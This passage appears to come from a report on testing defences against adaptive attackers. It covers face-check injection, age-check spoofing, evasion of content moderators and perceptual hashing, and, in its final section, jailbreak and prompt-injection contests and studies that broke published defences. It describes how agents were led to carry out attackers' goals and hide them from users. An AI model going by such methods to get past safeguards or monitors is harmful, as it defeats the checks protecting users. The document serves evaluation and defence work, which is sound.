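Holding up a tablet that plays a fake video to a phone's camera is a presentation attack, while feeding the same video directly into the phone's app is an injection attack. The Part 3 standard covers only attacks at the capture device, so it excludes injection attacks.

Injection removes many of the clues a detector could use, such as the edge of a screen or the flat surface of a photograph. It is also easy to repeat, since nobody has to hold up a mask for each attempt. It calls for different defences, such as checking whether the picture comes from a trusted camera, or flashing random colours on the user's face and looking for their reflection. A test therefore has to vary both the false video and how it enters the system.

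CEN/TS 18099, a European specification from 2024, was written for testing defences against injection attacks. ISO/IEC 25456 is the draft international standard, discussed earlier, that assigns points for discovering and exploiting an attack. For FIDO's remote face certificate, the vendor still only documents its protections against injection, and the laboratory checks the documents. The FIDO Alliance says future drafts may include attempts to break in.

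Vendors have begun to pay for the newer test. In November 2025, iProov (2025) announced that an accredited laboratory had tested its face check against the European specification. The company said that this test and its FIDO certificate made it the only vendor to meet the biometric requirements in NIST's new identity guidelines, but that is its own claim about its competitors. Buyers can still follow the announcement's example and ask for separate results for presentation and injection attacks, because a product that rejects every mask in the laboratory could still accept every injected video.

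### Age checks in Australia

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. Companies face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but the law does not penalise children or their parents.

An age check is also easier to fool than a face lock. A thief with a stolen phone has to look like its owner, but a child only has to show the camera an older face. In December 2025, the BBC reported that a 13-year-old had used a photograph of her mother to pass Snapchat's check in less than five minutes. A few months earlier, users of the chat service Discord in Britain had passed a face scan with a character from a video game. Because the face doesn't have to match a particular person's, the attack detector's APCER, the share of attacks it wrongly accepts as genuine, is close to the success rate of children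 who try this.

Before the law took effect, the government commissioned a trial of more than 60 age-checking technologies from 48 providers. The final report, published in 2025, concluded that age checks could be private, efficient and effective, but that no single method would suit every case. According to early results reported by the broadcaster ABC, face scans of school students estimated their age to within 18 months in 85% of cases.

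That figure is a poor guide to how many children a check would admit, because the result depends on where the platform sets the threshold. As a rough illustration, if estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true age and 85% fall within 18 months of it, their standard deviation is about 1.04 years.

| Estimated age needed to pass | Person aged 15½ gets in | Person aged 16½ is refused |
|---|---|---|
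| 16 | 32% | 32% |
| 18 | 1% | 92% |

Raising the threshold to 18 keeps out nearly all 15-year-olds who show their own face, but it also turns away most of the 16-year-olds entitled to an account. It does not stop a 15-year-old who shows a photograph of their mother. Real errors also don't follow a bell curve exactly, so the percentages don't predict how any product will perform.

In January 2026, Australia's online safety regulator said that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The country has only around two million people aged 10 to 15. Some of them must have had several accounts, and the total may also include abandoned accounts and people wrongly identified as children. The total shows that the platforms acted on a large scale, but it doesn't measure what share of children still had an account, because it excludes the accounts that remain.

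### Which comparisons are sound

It is tempting to set the trial's accuracy against the number of children still online and conclude that the technology failed. An invented example shows what is wrong with this. Suppose 1,000 children under 16 have accounts on a platform when the law takes effect:

- The platform never asks 400 of them for a check, because they gave a false date of birth years ago and nothing else made it suspicious.
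- It asks the other 600 to scan their faces, and 5% of them (30 children) pass with their own face.
- Of the 570 it refuses, 200 try again with an older person's face, and 120 succeed.

Altogether 550 children, or 55%, keep their accounts, and 400 of them never met the check. The software was still right about 95% of the children who showed it their own face, so a cooperative trial and a survey of families could report very different results and both be accurate. A better age estimator would affect only the 30 children whose age the software misjudged. Better attack detection might stop many of the 120 who deceived the check, but catching those who never met it requires a different way of deciding whom to check.

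Some comparisons are still reliable. If two products estimate the ages of the same students under the same conditions, the difference between their errors is a fair guide to which is more accurate. If the regulator asks similar families the same questions every few months, it can see whether use is falling, though not which measure caused the fall. A platform can compare two versions of its check by randomly assigning users to them and then verifying the ages of a sample of the accounts that passed. It would have to use some other method to verify them, because its own records list a child who got past the check as an adult.

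Comparing the trial with results from the field would require the same denominator for both. The most useful figure would be the share of under-16s reaching a face check who still had an account 30 days later, with separate counts for those who passed with their own face and those who used somebody else's. A trial that scans each student once also can't detect a child who fails at first but passes using the face of the third relative they try.

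### The cost to honest users

Every check rejects some people who should pass. At FIDO's 5% limit on false rejections, a service with a million honest users could reject 50,000 of them if each made one transaction. Most will succeed on a second try, but repeated failures often fall on the same people. An average rejection rate does not show this, just as an average across attacks does not show that one mask succeeded.

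False matches and false rejections can both affect some groups more than others, but for different reasons. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches between members of one group occur even with excellent pictures, possibly because the developer had too few photographs of that group for training. False rejections depend heavily on picture quality. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or very short people at an awkward angle. A buyer can fix some of this with a lamp or an adjustable mount, so the test should use the same cameras and lighting as the real system.

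The FIDO Alliance offers an optional test of whether a product rejects legitimate users from some groups more often than others. It requires a false reject rate below 6% in each of three age groups, two genders and three groups of skin tone, so a product could pass with 1% in one group and 5.9% in another. The test also looks at only one characteristic at a time. Combining them gives 18 groups, and 245 subjects would leave an average of fewer than 14 in each, too few to tell whether older women with dark skin, for example, are rejected more often than everyone else. The test doesn't compare how well the product protects each group from impostors, although the false match rates in Grother's talk suggest that this can vary even more than false rejection does.

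FIDO's test population contains nobody under 18, so its certificates provide no direct evidence of how well age checks work for 16- and 17-year-olds, some of whom have no passport or driving licence to show instead. Australian law forbids platforms from making government identity documents the only way to prove age. A platform should therefore also count how many people complete the alternative to showing these documents, because a 16-year-old who gives up after three failed scans looks the same in its records as a 14-year-old who was kept out.

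## Testing content moderation against people who disguise or misreport posts

Content moderation is the work of finding and removing posts that break a platform's rules. Software does much of the screening, and developers usually test it on past posts that people have labelled as allowed or forbidden. Software that judges 95% of those posts correctly may be less accurate after release, because someone who wants to get a forbidden post past it may only need to change the wording.

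But people wrote those posts under earlier rules, when they had no reason to disguise words that nobody was removing. Instagram, for example, banned searches for several tags that communities used to promote eating disorders. *#thyghgapp*, a study of 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014, found that users replaced the banned tags with respelled variants, which grew more complex over time. A filter that looked for the original tags would score perfectly on posts from before the ban but miss every variant. The variants mattered beyond their number because posts under them discussed self-harm, isolation and suicide more often than posts in the wider community did, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016).

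### Spam filtering as a game

Researchers first worked this problem out formally for email. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Their filter was naive Bayes, the standard method at the time, which adds up the evidence word by word. Slightly simplified, the score is

score = log( P(spam) / P(genuine) ) + Σ log( P(word | spam) / P(word | genuine) )

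The filter raises a message's score for words common in spam, lowers it for words common in genuine mail, and blocks the message if its score is above a threshold. The spammer then makes a best response, as the loan applicants did. In the experiment, each change subtracted 1 from the spammer's payoff and a delivery added 20, so the spammer could add or replace about 20 words.

The test data were 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table shows how many spam messages got through when the penalty for blocking genuine mail was lowest.

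| What the spammer does | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the message unaltered | 94 | not tested |
| Adds harmless words | 481 | 93 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The filter would have stopped 80% of spam in an ordinary test, but it stopped none once the spammer added words. The second filter stopped almost as much of the altered spam as the first had stopped of the original, without blocking more genuine mail.

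Both results are extremes because they assume each side knows everything about the other. Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*, but they found efficient ways for attackers to learn enough about simple filters to evade them.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter keep adapting to each other. When the spammer added words to messages, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that helped spam through in one round became suspicious in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and they became useful again. A tester who measured only one round could have seen either the higher or the lower level.

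### Scoring what a post says

Moderation software mainly uses classifiers, which score how likely a new post is to break a rule, and matching, which compares the post with fingerprints of material already banned. People get past a classifier by changing the wording or the part of a picture that it relies on, and past matching by altering a copy until the software no longer matches it to the original.

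*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) tested a well-known classifier soon after its release. Perspective gives comments a toxicity score from 0 to 100%. The researchers took nine abusive phrases from Perspective's demonstration website, which scored between 79% and 91%. After small spelling changes that a reader would easily see through, the same phrases scored between 2% and 20%. When the researchers negated the phrases so that they were no longer insults, they still scored between 65% and 84%. The researchers chose the phrases and changes by hand, so the results are good evidence that evasion was easy in 2017 but don't show how often it would succeed.

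Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, made such checks systematic. They interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 3,728 short test posts in 29 groups, each of which tests one ability. Eighteen groups contain hateful posts, and the other eleven contain harmless posts that resemble them. Perspective's results in December 2020 were very uneven:

- It caught between 68% and 89% of hateful posts in the five groups with altered spelling.
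- It correctly left alone only 16% of posts that quoted hate in order to condemn it, and 18% of those that condemned it without quoting.
- It correctly left alone 4% of posts that negated a hateful statement.

SiftNinja, a competing product, had the opposite fault. It left 87% of the harmless posts alone but caught only 9% of the hateful ones. Judging either product by just one of these figures would be badly misleading.

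Perspective's spelling results look better in HateCheck than in the 2017 test, although the phrases were different and Röttger's group used Perspective's score for attacks on identity rather than for toxicity. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), a paper on negated insults, reports no significant improvement since 2017. HateCheck's negation results are consistent with that finding, but its spelling results are not. Neither set of results shows how Perspective would handle new disguises, because HateCheck is a static attack set. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result rules out only one weakness.

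### Language models as moderators

Many platforms have moved from small classifiers to large language models, which can take context into account. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing these models realistically. It started with 5,002 Chinese posts that had escaped moderation on real platforms until users reported them, including gambling adverts, pornography, abuse and spam. A language model then rewrote the posts over 12 rounds, using the moderator's decisions and stated reasons. A rewrite counted as a success only if it got past the moderator and a second check found the harmful meaning still recognisable.

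| Moderator | Missed, original posts | Missed after 12 rounds, still readable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average of all seven leading models tested | 38.4% | 80.3% |

GPT-5.5 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by more than five points on the original posts, but that lead disappeared after the rewriting. Most of the increase came in the early rounds. Training smaller models on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform hardly helped. One improved from 92.2% to 89.1%, and the other two got slightly worse.

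Every post in the collection had already fooled a platform, so the 38.4% is not an ordinary miss rate. The 80.3% also depends on which model does the rewriting. The model that Jian and colleagues normally used succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro 73% of the time. A weaker model succeeded 40% of the time, and GPT-5.5 succeeded only 12% of the time, mostly because GPT-5.5 refused or wrote something harmless. Real posters seldom get a moderator's reasons, so they might learn to evade moderation more slowly than the models.

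Jian and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they call their figure of 80.3% a conservative lower bound. Their reason is that people recognised harm in many rewrites that the automatic check had rejected as unreadable. In their sample of 438 rewrites that had passed moderation, people judged 77% of those the check had rejected to be harmful, but also judged 16% of those it had accepted to be harmless. Applying these shares to the 80.3% puts the true average between about 67% and 82%, depending on how many of the rejected rewrites got past the moderators. This whole range is far above the starting point.

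In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) disguised harmful messages through the visual arrangement of the text and tested them on real readers and 13 moderation systems. They allowed three tries against each system. Readers recognised more than 86% of the messages, while the systems detected fewer than 1%. People scrolling through a feed may recognise fewer, because they probably pay less attention than paid participants and the researchers had picked the arrangements that people in earlier rounds of the study found easiest to read. But the gap is wide enough that much less attentive readers could still recognise far more messages than the systems detected.

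### Coded words and the people who use them

"Algospeak" is users' term for words invented to avoid automatic moderation, such as "unalive" for "die". Algospeak is hard to measure because the words keep changing and the people who use them don't want software to find them.

Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, measured how many creators of Chinese film-recap videos disguise words in their captions. Creators can alter these captions without changing the spoken commentary. Zhao extracted the captions of 200,913 videos from 96 YouTube channels and looked for Chinese characters replaced with Latin letters. About 80% of the creators had made such replacements. The true share who disguise words may be higher, because the method doesn't count emoji or substitute words. However, film recaps contain a lot of violence and sex, so the figure probably doesn't apply to milder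 genres such as cooking videos.

Most of these creators were strategic but not adversarial. They were describing films, and Zhao argues that their beliefs about moderation influenced them more than the rules platforms enforced. They also avoided words such as "first" and "most", because Chinese law restricts absolute claims in advertising. A moderator that treated every altered word as a violation would therefore remove many film reviews. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, take the more promising approach of telling a language model how people construct coded expressions, so that it can work out what new ones mean. They tested this on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky and found that a comprehensive description of the methods was useful for detection.

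People who disguise a post also risk making it unintelligible. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) took 20 false statements about COVID-19 and disguised up to five words in each, in seven different ways. They then asked language models to detect the misinformation and to recover the original words. With GPT-4o-mini, half the statements escaped detection at an average of 2.7 disguised words, but the model could recover the original in only 40% of cases after a single disguised word. With one kind of respelling, detection failed before recovery did. Half the statements escaped detection at 4.2 disguised words, and the model could still recover most of the originals up to about 4.6.

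These readers were language models, and people who share a joke or a hobby can understand far more than an outsider. The readers in Yang's study, for example, did well on messages that moderation models missed almost entirely. A tester who uses a model to judge whether a rewrite still makes sense may therefore conclude too early that the evader's audience can no longer understand it.

### Matching copies of known material

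For pictures and videos that a platform has already banned, matching is cheaper than judging each copy afresh. The software computes a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that changes only slightly when the picture does. It then flags a new picture X if the distance between its fingerprint h(X) and that of any banned picture Xᵢ is no greater than a threshold T:

d( h(X), h(Xᵢ) ) ≤ T

The software treats two pictures as a match if the distance between their fingerprints is below a threshold, T, so it can recognise a resized or slightly blurred copy. An evader can avoid a match by altering a picture just enough to push the distance above T while keeping the picture recognisable. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tried this on five common fingerprinting methods and succeeded with more than 99.9% of images. The changes varied so much that adding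 altered copies to the list of banned pictures would have done little to prevent evasion. A higher threshold would have made evasion harder, but they estimated that it would probably also have flagged more than a billion images a day on a large messaging service.

The setting favoured the attacker, who could compute as many fingerprints as they liked because the matching software ran on their own phone. A platform can remove that advantage by keeping the software on its servers, though perhaps not for long. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) cites attacks that evaded server-side matching with a limited number of queries, and adds that a change that defeats one method is likely to defeat others. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) found that Apple's method, NeuralHash, was not robust to evasion either.

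Testers don't need forbidden pictures to check whether a filter catches altered copies of banned images. They can put digital fingerprints of holiday photographs on a private list of banned material, pay people to get altered copies past the filter, and ask other people whether they still recognise the photographs in those copies.

### The Christchurch video

In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed on Facebook his attack on worshippers at mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, published an account of what followed (Rosen (2019), in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*). Fewer than 200 people watched live, and none of them reported the video. The first report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook's classifiers did not detect the video, because they had been trained on very few examples of such footage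 and had to avoid flagging thousands of harmless video game streams. The video had about 4,000 views before Facebook took it down.

By then somebody had posted a link to a copy on 8chan, an online forum. Facebook fingerprinted the original to block further uploads, but copies kept getting through. Some people edited the video deliberately to defeat the matching. Many others defeated it unintentionally by filming a television or recording their screen, which changed the picture. Facebook eventually found more than 800 visually distinct versions. It added a system that compared soundtracks, since a copy can look different and still sound the same. On YouTube, attempted uploads peaked at one per second, according to The Atlantic's *Why The New Zealand Shooting Video Keeps Circulating* (2019).

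In the first 24 hours Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 after they had appeared. Its first statement, Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019), led with the total of 1.5 million. It is easy to conclude that the matching stopped 80% of copies and missed 20%, and The Atlantic duly gave 300,000 as the number that had slipped past. But that is only the number that slipped past and that Facebook later found. If B is the number blocked, R the number removed later and U the number never found, the share missed at upload is

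(R + U) / (B + R + U)

If U is zero, the result is 20%. If another 300,000 copies had stayed up, it would be 33%, and with 1.5 million it would be 60%. Facebook's removal figures would be the same in all three cases. A platform that got worse at finding copies would report fewer removals, which could look as if fewer people were posting them.

The 1.2 million counts attempts, so somebody who tries a blocked file ten times adds ten to the total and makes the matching look more successful. To estimate U, a platform has to look at material that it did not remove. It could have reviewers check a random sample of the videos that people watched that day. A rare video would need an enormous sample, so the platform would have to sample more heavily where copies are likely and correct for that afterwards. Counting views also measures harm better than counting files, since one copy with a million views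 does more harm than a thousand that nobody opened.

### False reports

User reports can catch posts that software misses, as they eventually did in the Christchurch case, but people can also use them to get legitimate posts removed. Suppose a platform automatically hides a post once 20 accounts have reported it. A group that dislikes a journalist can then agree to report everything she publishes. Nobody in the group has to disguise anything, and the platform's records will show 20 reports, after which the post was hidden, as they would for a post that broke the rules.

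False reports may have a lasting effect if the platform learns from them. Hosseini and colleagues noticed that Perspective's website asked users to correct its scores, and warned that hostile users could teach it to give abusive phrases low scores. False corrections could presumably also raise the scores of harmless phrases.

A test of false reporting needs posts known to be legitimate. In a hypothetical example, a tester puts 300 of them on a closed copy of the platform and randomly assigns them to three equal groups. Nobody reports the first group, and the platform removes 1 post. One person reports each post in the second group, and the platform removes 2. Twenty paid people work together to get each post in the third group removed. They see the result, may try again with a different complaint, and earn a bonus for every removal. The platform removes 18 of these posts, so coordination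 has raised wrongful removals from 2% to 18%. A campaign against one post should count as one attempt, however many reports it contains, because counting each report separately would make the success rate look tiny.

The sample should include posts that quote abuse to condemn it. Perspective misclassified more than 80% of these posts in HateCheck, so a reviewer who relies on a score like Perspective's could easily uphold false reports.

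The tester should also include some forbidden posts that one honest person reports. A platform could defeat every false campaign by ignoring reports, and these posts would show whether it does. How the platform sorts reports also matters. At the time of the Christchurch video, Facebook sped up review of a recently ended broadcast only if someone had reported it for suicide, and the early reports of the video gave other reasons. Rosen said Facebook was considering adding categories that get faster review. That would help honest reporters, but false reporters could choose the fastest category too.

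### A test in rounds

Suppose an online marketplace bans adverts for a slimming pill and wants to know how well its moderator handles adverts that people rewrite to evade it. The pill doesn't exist, so understanding an advert for it can't harm participants. The numbers below are invented.

Paid writers produce 200 adverts and submit them to a closed copy of the moderator, which stays unchanged during the test. They see as much of each decision as an ordinary user would, then rewrite any adverts that didn't get through. Every version that gets through goes to ten readers who resemble the pill's likely buyers and have not seen the original. The readers write down what they think the post offers. If at least six get it right, the advert succeeds and the writer earns a bonus. Otherwise it goes back to the writer for the next round.

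| Round | Adverts submitted | Got past the moderator | Of these, still understood | Total successes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 200 | 20 | 20 | 20 (10%) |
| Rewrite 1 | 180 | 60 | 45 | 65 (32.5%) |
| Rewrite 2 | 135 | 50 | 30 | 95 (47.5%) |
| Rewrite 3 | 105 | 35 | 15 | 110 (55%) |
| Rewrite 4 | 90 | 25 | 5 | 115 (57.5%) |

A test on the first versions alone would have given a miss rate of 10%. After four rewrites, 57.5% of the adverts had succeeded. The last round added only five adverts, so a fifth rewrite would probably change little. The writers made 710 submissions, of which 16% succeeded. The marketplace needs the 57.5% figure to estimate how many advertisers will get through, and the 16% figure to estimate how many failed attempts it could detect along the way. Hosseini and colleagues suggested blocking users for a while after repeated failures, and rerunning this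 test with such a limit would show how much it helps.

Of the 85 adverts that never succeeded, the moderator was still stopping 65 at the end. The other 20 got past it, but most readers no longer understood them. Counting those 20 as ordinary misses would be unfair to the moderator, which had forced the writers to give up most of their audience. Dalvi and colleagues assumed the same limit for spammers, who gain nothing from a message so altered that it no longer sells the product. But they are not complete failures for the writers either, because some readers did understand. Jian and colleagues' scoring formula can handle this if real readers supply one of its terms:

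reach = average of b × c

Here b is 1 if the final version gets past the moderator and 0 if it doesn't, and c is the share of readers who understand it. If readers understand the 115 successful adverts 90% of the time and the 20 obscure ones 25% of the time, the reach is (115 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.25) / 200, or about 54%.

How much a smaller audience reduces the harm depends on what the poster wants. A pill seller needs strangers to understand the advert, but somebody who threatens a former partner needs only one reader, and a community with its own code may want outsiders to stay confused. Readers also learn what disguised terms mean. The Instagram tags would have meant little to most people at first, and the smaller group that used them talked more about suicide. The tester should therefore show the final versions to a second group of readers who have already seen several earlier ones. If this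 group understands many more of them than the first group did, the moderator's partial success will not last.

### What stricter moderation costs

Suppose the marketplace lowers the score at which it removes a post, and the final success rate falls from 57.5% to 40% in a repeat of the test with new writers. The marketplace also has to run a random sample of honest posts through both settings, which might show that wrongful removals rise from 0.1% to 0.4%.

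The stricter setting looks less attractive once the marketplace considers how many honest posts it receives. If it receives 2,000 pill adverts and a million honest posts a day, the stricter setting stops 350 more adverts and removes 3,000 more honest posts, or between eight and nine for every extra advert stopped. The true ratio is likely to differ, because not every advertiser is as persistent as a paid writer. Many people would accept that many wrongful removals for a few days to stop a video of a massacre, and Facebook did remove copies that users had shared to condemn the attack. Removing that many honest posts to stop adverts for slimming pills is much harder to justify.

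The average also doesn't show which honest users lose their posts. The honest posts most like the adverts are warnings from people the pill has made ill, and the stricter setting might remove 45% of those, up from 10%. HateCheck tests for the same kind of error by including harmless posts that resemble hate speech. EvoHarmBench has no harmless posts of this kind, so a moderator that removed every post would get a perfect score on it.

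Honest users whose warnings are removed will rewrite their posts too. The tester can pay a second set of writers to get removed warnings back up, and record how many attempts they need and how many writers give up. If these writers end up using the same coded spellings as the pill sellers, the next attempt to catch those spellings will remove the warnings again.

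## Testing language models with attackers who adapt

Anyone who can type can attack a language model, and can usually try again within seconds. This makes realistic attackers easier to recruit than in biometrics or on the road, but many developers still measure security mainly by replaying old attacks.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues note that jailbreaks usually aim to extract material that could harm the public, while injections harm a particular user, for example by sending private files to the attacker.

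Jailbreaks and prompt injections need different tests. A jailbreak tester lets participants use the whole conversation for their attack. An injection tester limits them to one email, file or web page within someone else's task, and must decide how much they may see of what the agent then does. The defences also affect honest users differently. A model hardened against jailbreaks may refuse harmless requests, while an agent hardened against injection may leave its user's task unfinished.

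### How a static benchmark produces a score

AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection, pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and plants a prewritten message in something the agent will read. A program then checks what the agent did. The attack success rate is the share of these pairs in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal. A second score, utility, is the share of user tasks that the agent completed. HarmBench, a similar benchmark for jailbreaks, uses a list of harmful requests and a classifier that judges the answers.

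For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection, a company that publishes its model's weights, ran its model Beam and ten others through 949 attacked episodes based on AgentDojo, with the same planted message every time. Beam carried out the attacker's goal in 3.1% of them, and in 0.3% once Reflection had added a short instruction to treat retrieved text as data. Inkling 1T carried out the goal in 43.4% of episodes, and Nemotron 3 Ultra in 1.2%. But Nemotron completed only 61% of tasks even when nobody attacked it, and an agent that does less is also less likely to carry out an attacker's goal.

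A test like this would give a buyer reason to avoid an unprotected Inkling, but Reflection notes that it measures resistance to one fixed attack. The security company Gray Swan also tested Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Single injection attempts rarely worked, but Shade found a working attack in most scenarios when it kept searching.

Developers can overfit to a static benchmark without intending to cheat. They have the list of attacks while they build the defence, so they train on it or on something like it, reword their instructions to the model until the score improves, and publish the version that did best. In most of machine learning, fitting familiar cases still helps a little with new ones, but attackers have good reason to make new attacks unlike the familiar ones.

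### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, attacked 12 published defences in October 2025. Most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. There were four families of attacker, all of which try something, see how well it did and adjust:

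- Gradient-based attackers use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text would help most.
- Reinforcement-learning attackers are language models that researchers keep training on the results of their own attempts.
- Search-based attackers keep a pool of attempts and have a language model vary the promising ones.
- Human attackers rely on experience, imagination and trial and error.

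Three of the defences add or rearrange instructions. Adaptive search almost always defeated two of them, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and reinforcement learning defeated the third, RPO, in 98% of cases. Another three defences train the model on known attacks. Of these, Circuit Breakers and StruQ failed every time, while the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% on the static benchmark to 96% under adaptive attack.

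Four more defences filter the model's inputs or outputs. Three let through at least 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel failed in every case. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON beat it 76% of the time, and one who knew exactly how it worked beat it 95% of the time. Keeping MELON's design secret would therefore have lowered the attacker's success rate by at most 19 percentage points.

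The table gives the results for the defences that they tested on AgentDojo with two ordinary models. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive search | Gemini 2.5 Pro: user tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: static attack | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 74 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 75 | 0 | 47 |
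| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 73 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI filter | 15 | 90 | 39 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard filter | 0 | 71 | 39 | 0 | 49 |
| PromptGuard filter | 26 | 94 | 72 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor filter | 28 | 90 | 59 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 58 | 0 | 71 |

On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never worked, with or without a defence, so the benchmark could no longer show whether a defence helped. On Gemini, PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the model completed barely half as many user tasks with it as without it.

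The "above 90%" result depends partly on the underlying model. No attack rate in the last column reaches 90%, although Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would achieve it. They also conclude that defences based on instructions offer no improvement over an undefended model. That is hard to reconcile with the results on GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting lowered the attack rate from 75% to 47%. The drop may be due to chance, since results varied a lot between searches, but the test is worth repeating.

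Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker some advantages over most outsiders, including plenty of computing power and, against the filters, access to the filter's confidence score. They also left out one promising kind of defence, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads anything a stranger could have written. That defence would have made the attack fail automatically in most of their scenarios, but it doesn't suit every job, because sometimes the right next step depends on what an email says. The study is very strong evidence against the claims made for these 12 defences, but much weaker evidence that no defence can work. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that even the filters are useful against casual attackers.

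### More than 500 people and one search program

For the human attacks they ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat every challenge.

People and the search program attacked the same models and defences in 29 scenarios. The program had only one run per scenario and succeeded in 69% of them. People collectively succeeded in all 29, but a scenario counted as broken if any one person broke it. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than it. Pooling everyone's results is fair if the likely opponent is a community that swaps tricks, but individual scores are more relevant to a company worried about one disgruntled customer.

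The competition's success rates per submission were much lower, between 0% and 44%, partly because a submission counted only if the agent also completed the user's own task. The program did not have to meet that requirement. Each defended challenge had a matching undefended version. Surprisingly, attackers did better against the defended version in 17 of the 30 pairs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, they succeeded in 28.8% of submissions without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it.

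Participants chose which challenges to enter and how often to submit, and some may have practised on one version before trying the other, so the results are not enough to conclude that Spotlighting helps attackers.

### The prompt injection contest of 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger contest, which Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer screen. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer to the user.

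Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts include trial runs that participants never sent to the judges. The overall success rate was 3.2% of all attempts, or 12.8% of the 67,634 formal submissions. Despite the low success rate against Claude Opus 4.5, participants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

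The requirement to hide the attack also lowers the measured success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but roughly half of those did not count because the agent's answer did not hide the attack. Excluding them is right for an attacker who needs to go unnoticed for weeks. An attacker who wants a single bank transfer may not need to hide it once the money has gone, so the 16% is closer to the risk in that case.

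About 50 participants accounted for 88% of the activity, while many others tried only a few times. The success rates therefore mostly describe a small group of enthusiasts. These enthusiasts probably did not concentrate on certain models, since most models attracted between 130 and 160 people, and attacks did not succeed noticeably more often against models with more attackers. Such concentration would have been a serious problem for the ranking.

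Successes on each model rose almost in a straight line with the number of attempts. The line would have flattened if participants had been running out of weaknesses to exploit, but it never did, even for the most robust models. A longer contest would therefore probably have produced more successes at about the same rate. The steady rise doesn't show that participants kept finding new weaknesses, because the organisers removed exact duplicates but kept near copies. One family of 63 almost identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. For some models the line became steeper for a while, possibly because somebody found an attack that worked widely and reused it.

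### From robust models to weak ones

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. But of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A tester with a small budget can therefore put the best attackers on the most robust model and replay their successful attacks on the rest. Testing the weakest model first would quickly produce many successful attacks, but hardly any would be informative about the other models. Forty-four attacks is a small sample, though, and participants could adapt attacks that had worked on one model for use on another, which may make transfer look easier than it is.

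The replays also showed that single trials are noisy. Many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had worked on before. Each attack ran only once per model during the contest, so some successes were lucky, and some failed attacks would have worked on a second try.

### Why the rates are called an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. Participants saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. A real attacker who sends a malicious email usually has to guess what the recipient's agent is doing and which tools it has. The organisers also asked companies to switch off the additional filters that normally protect their products.

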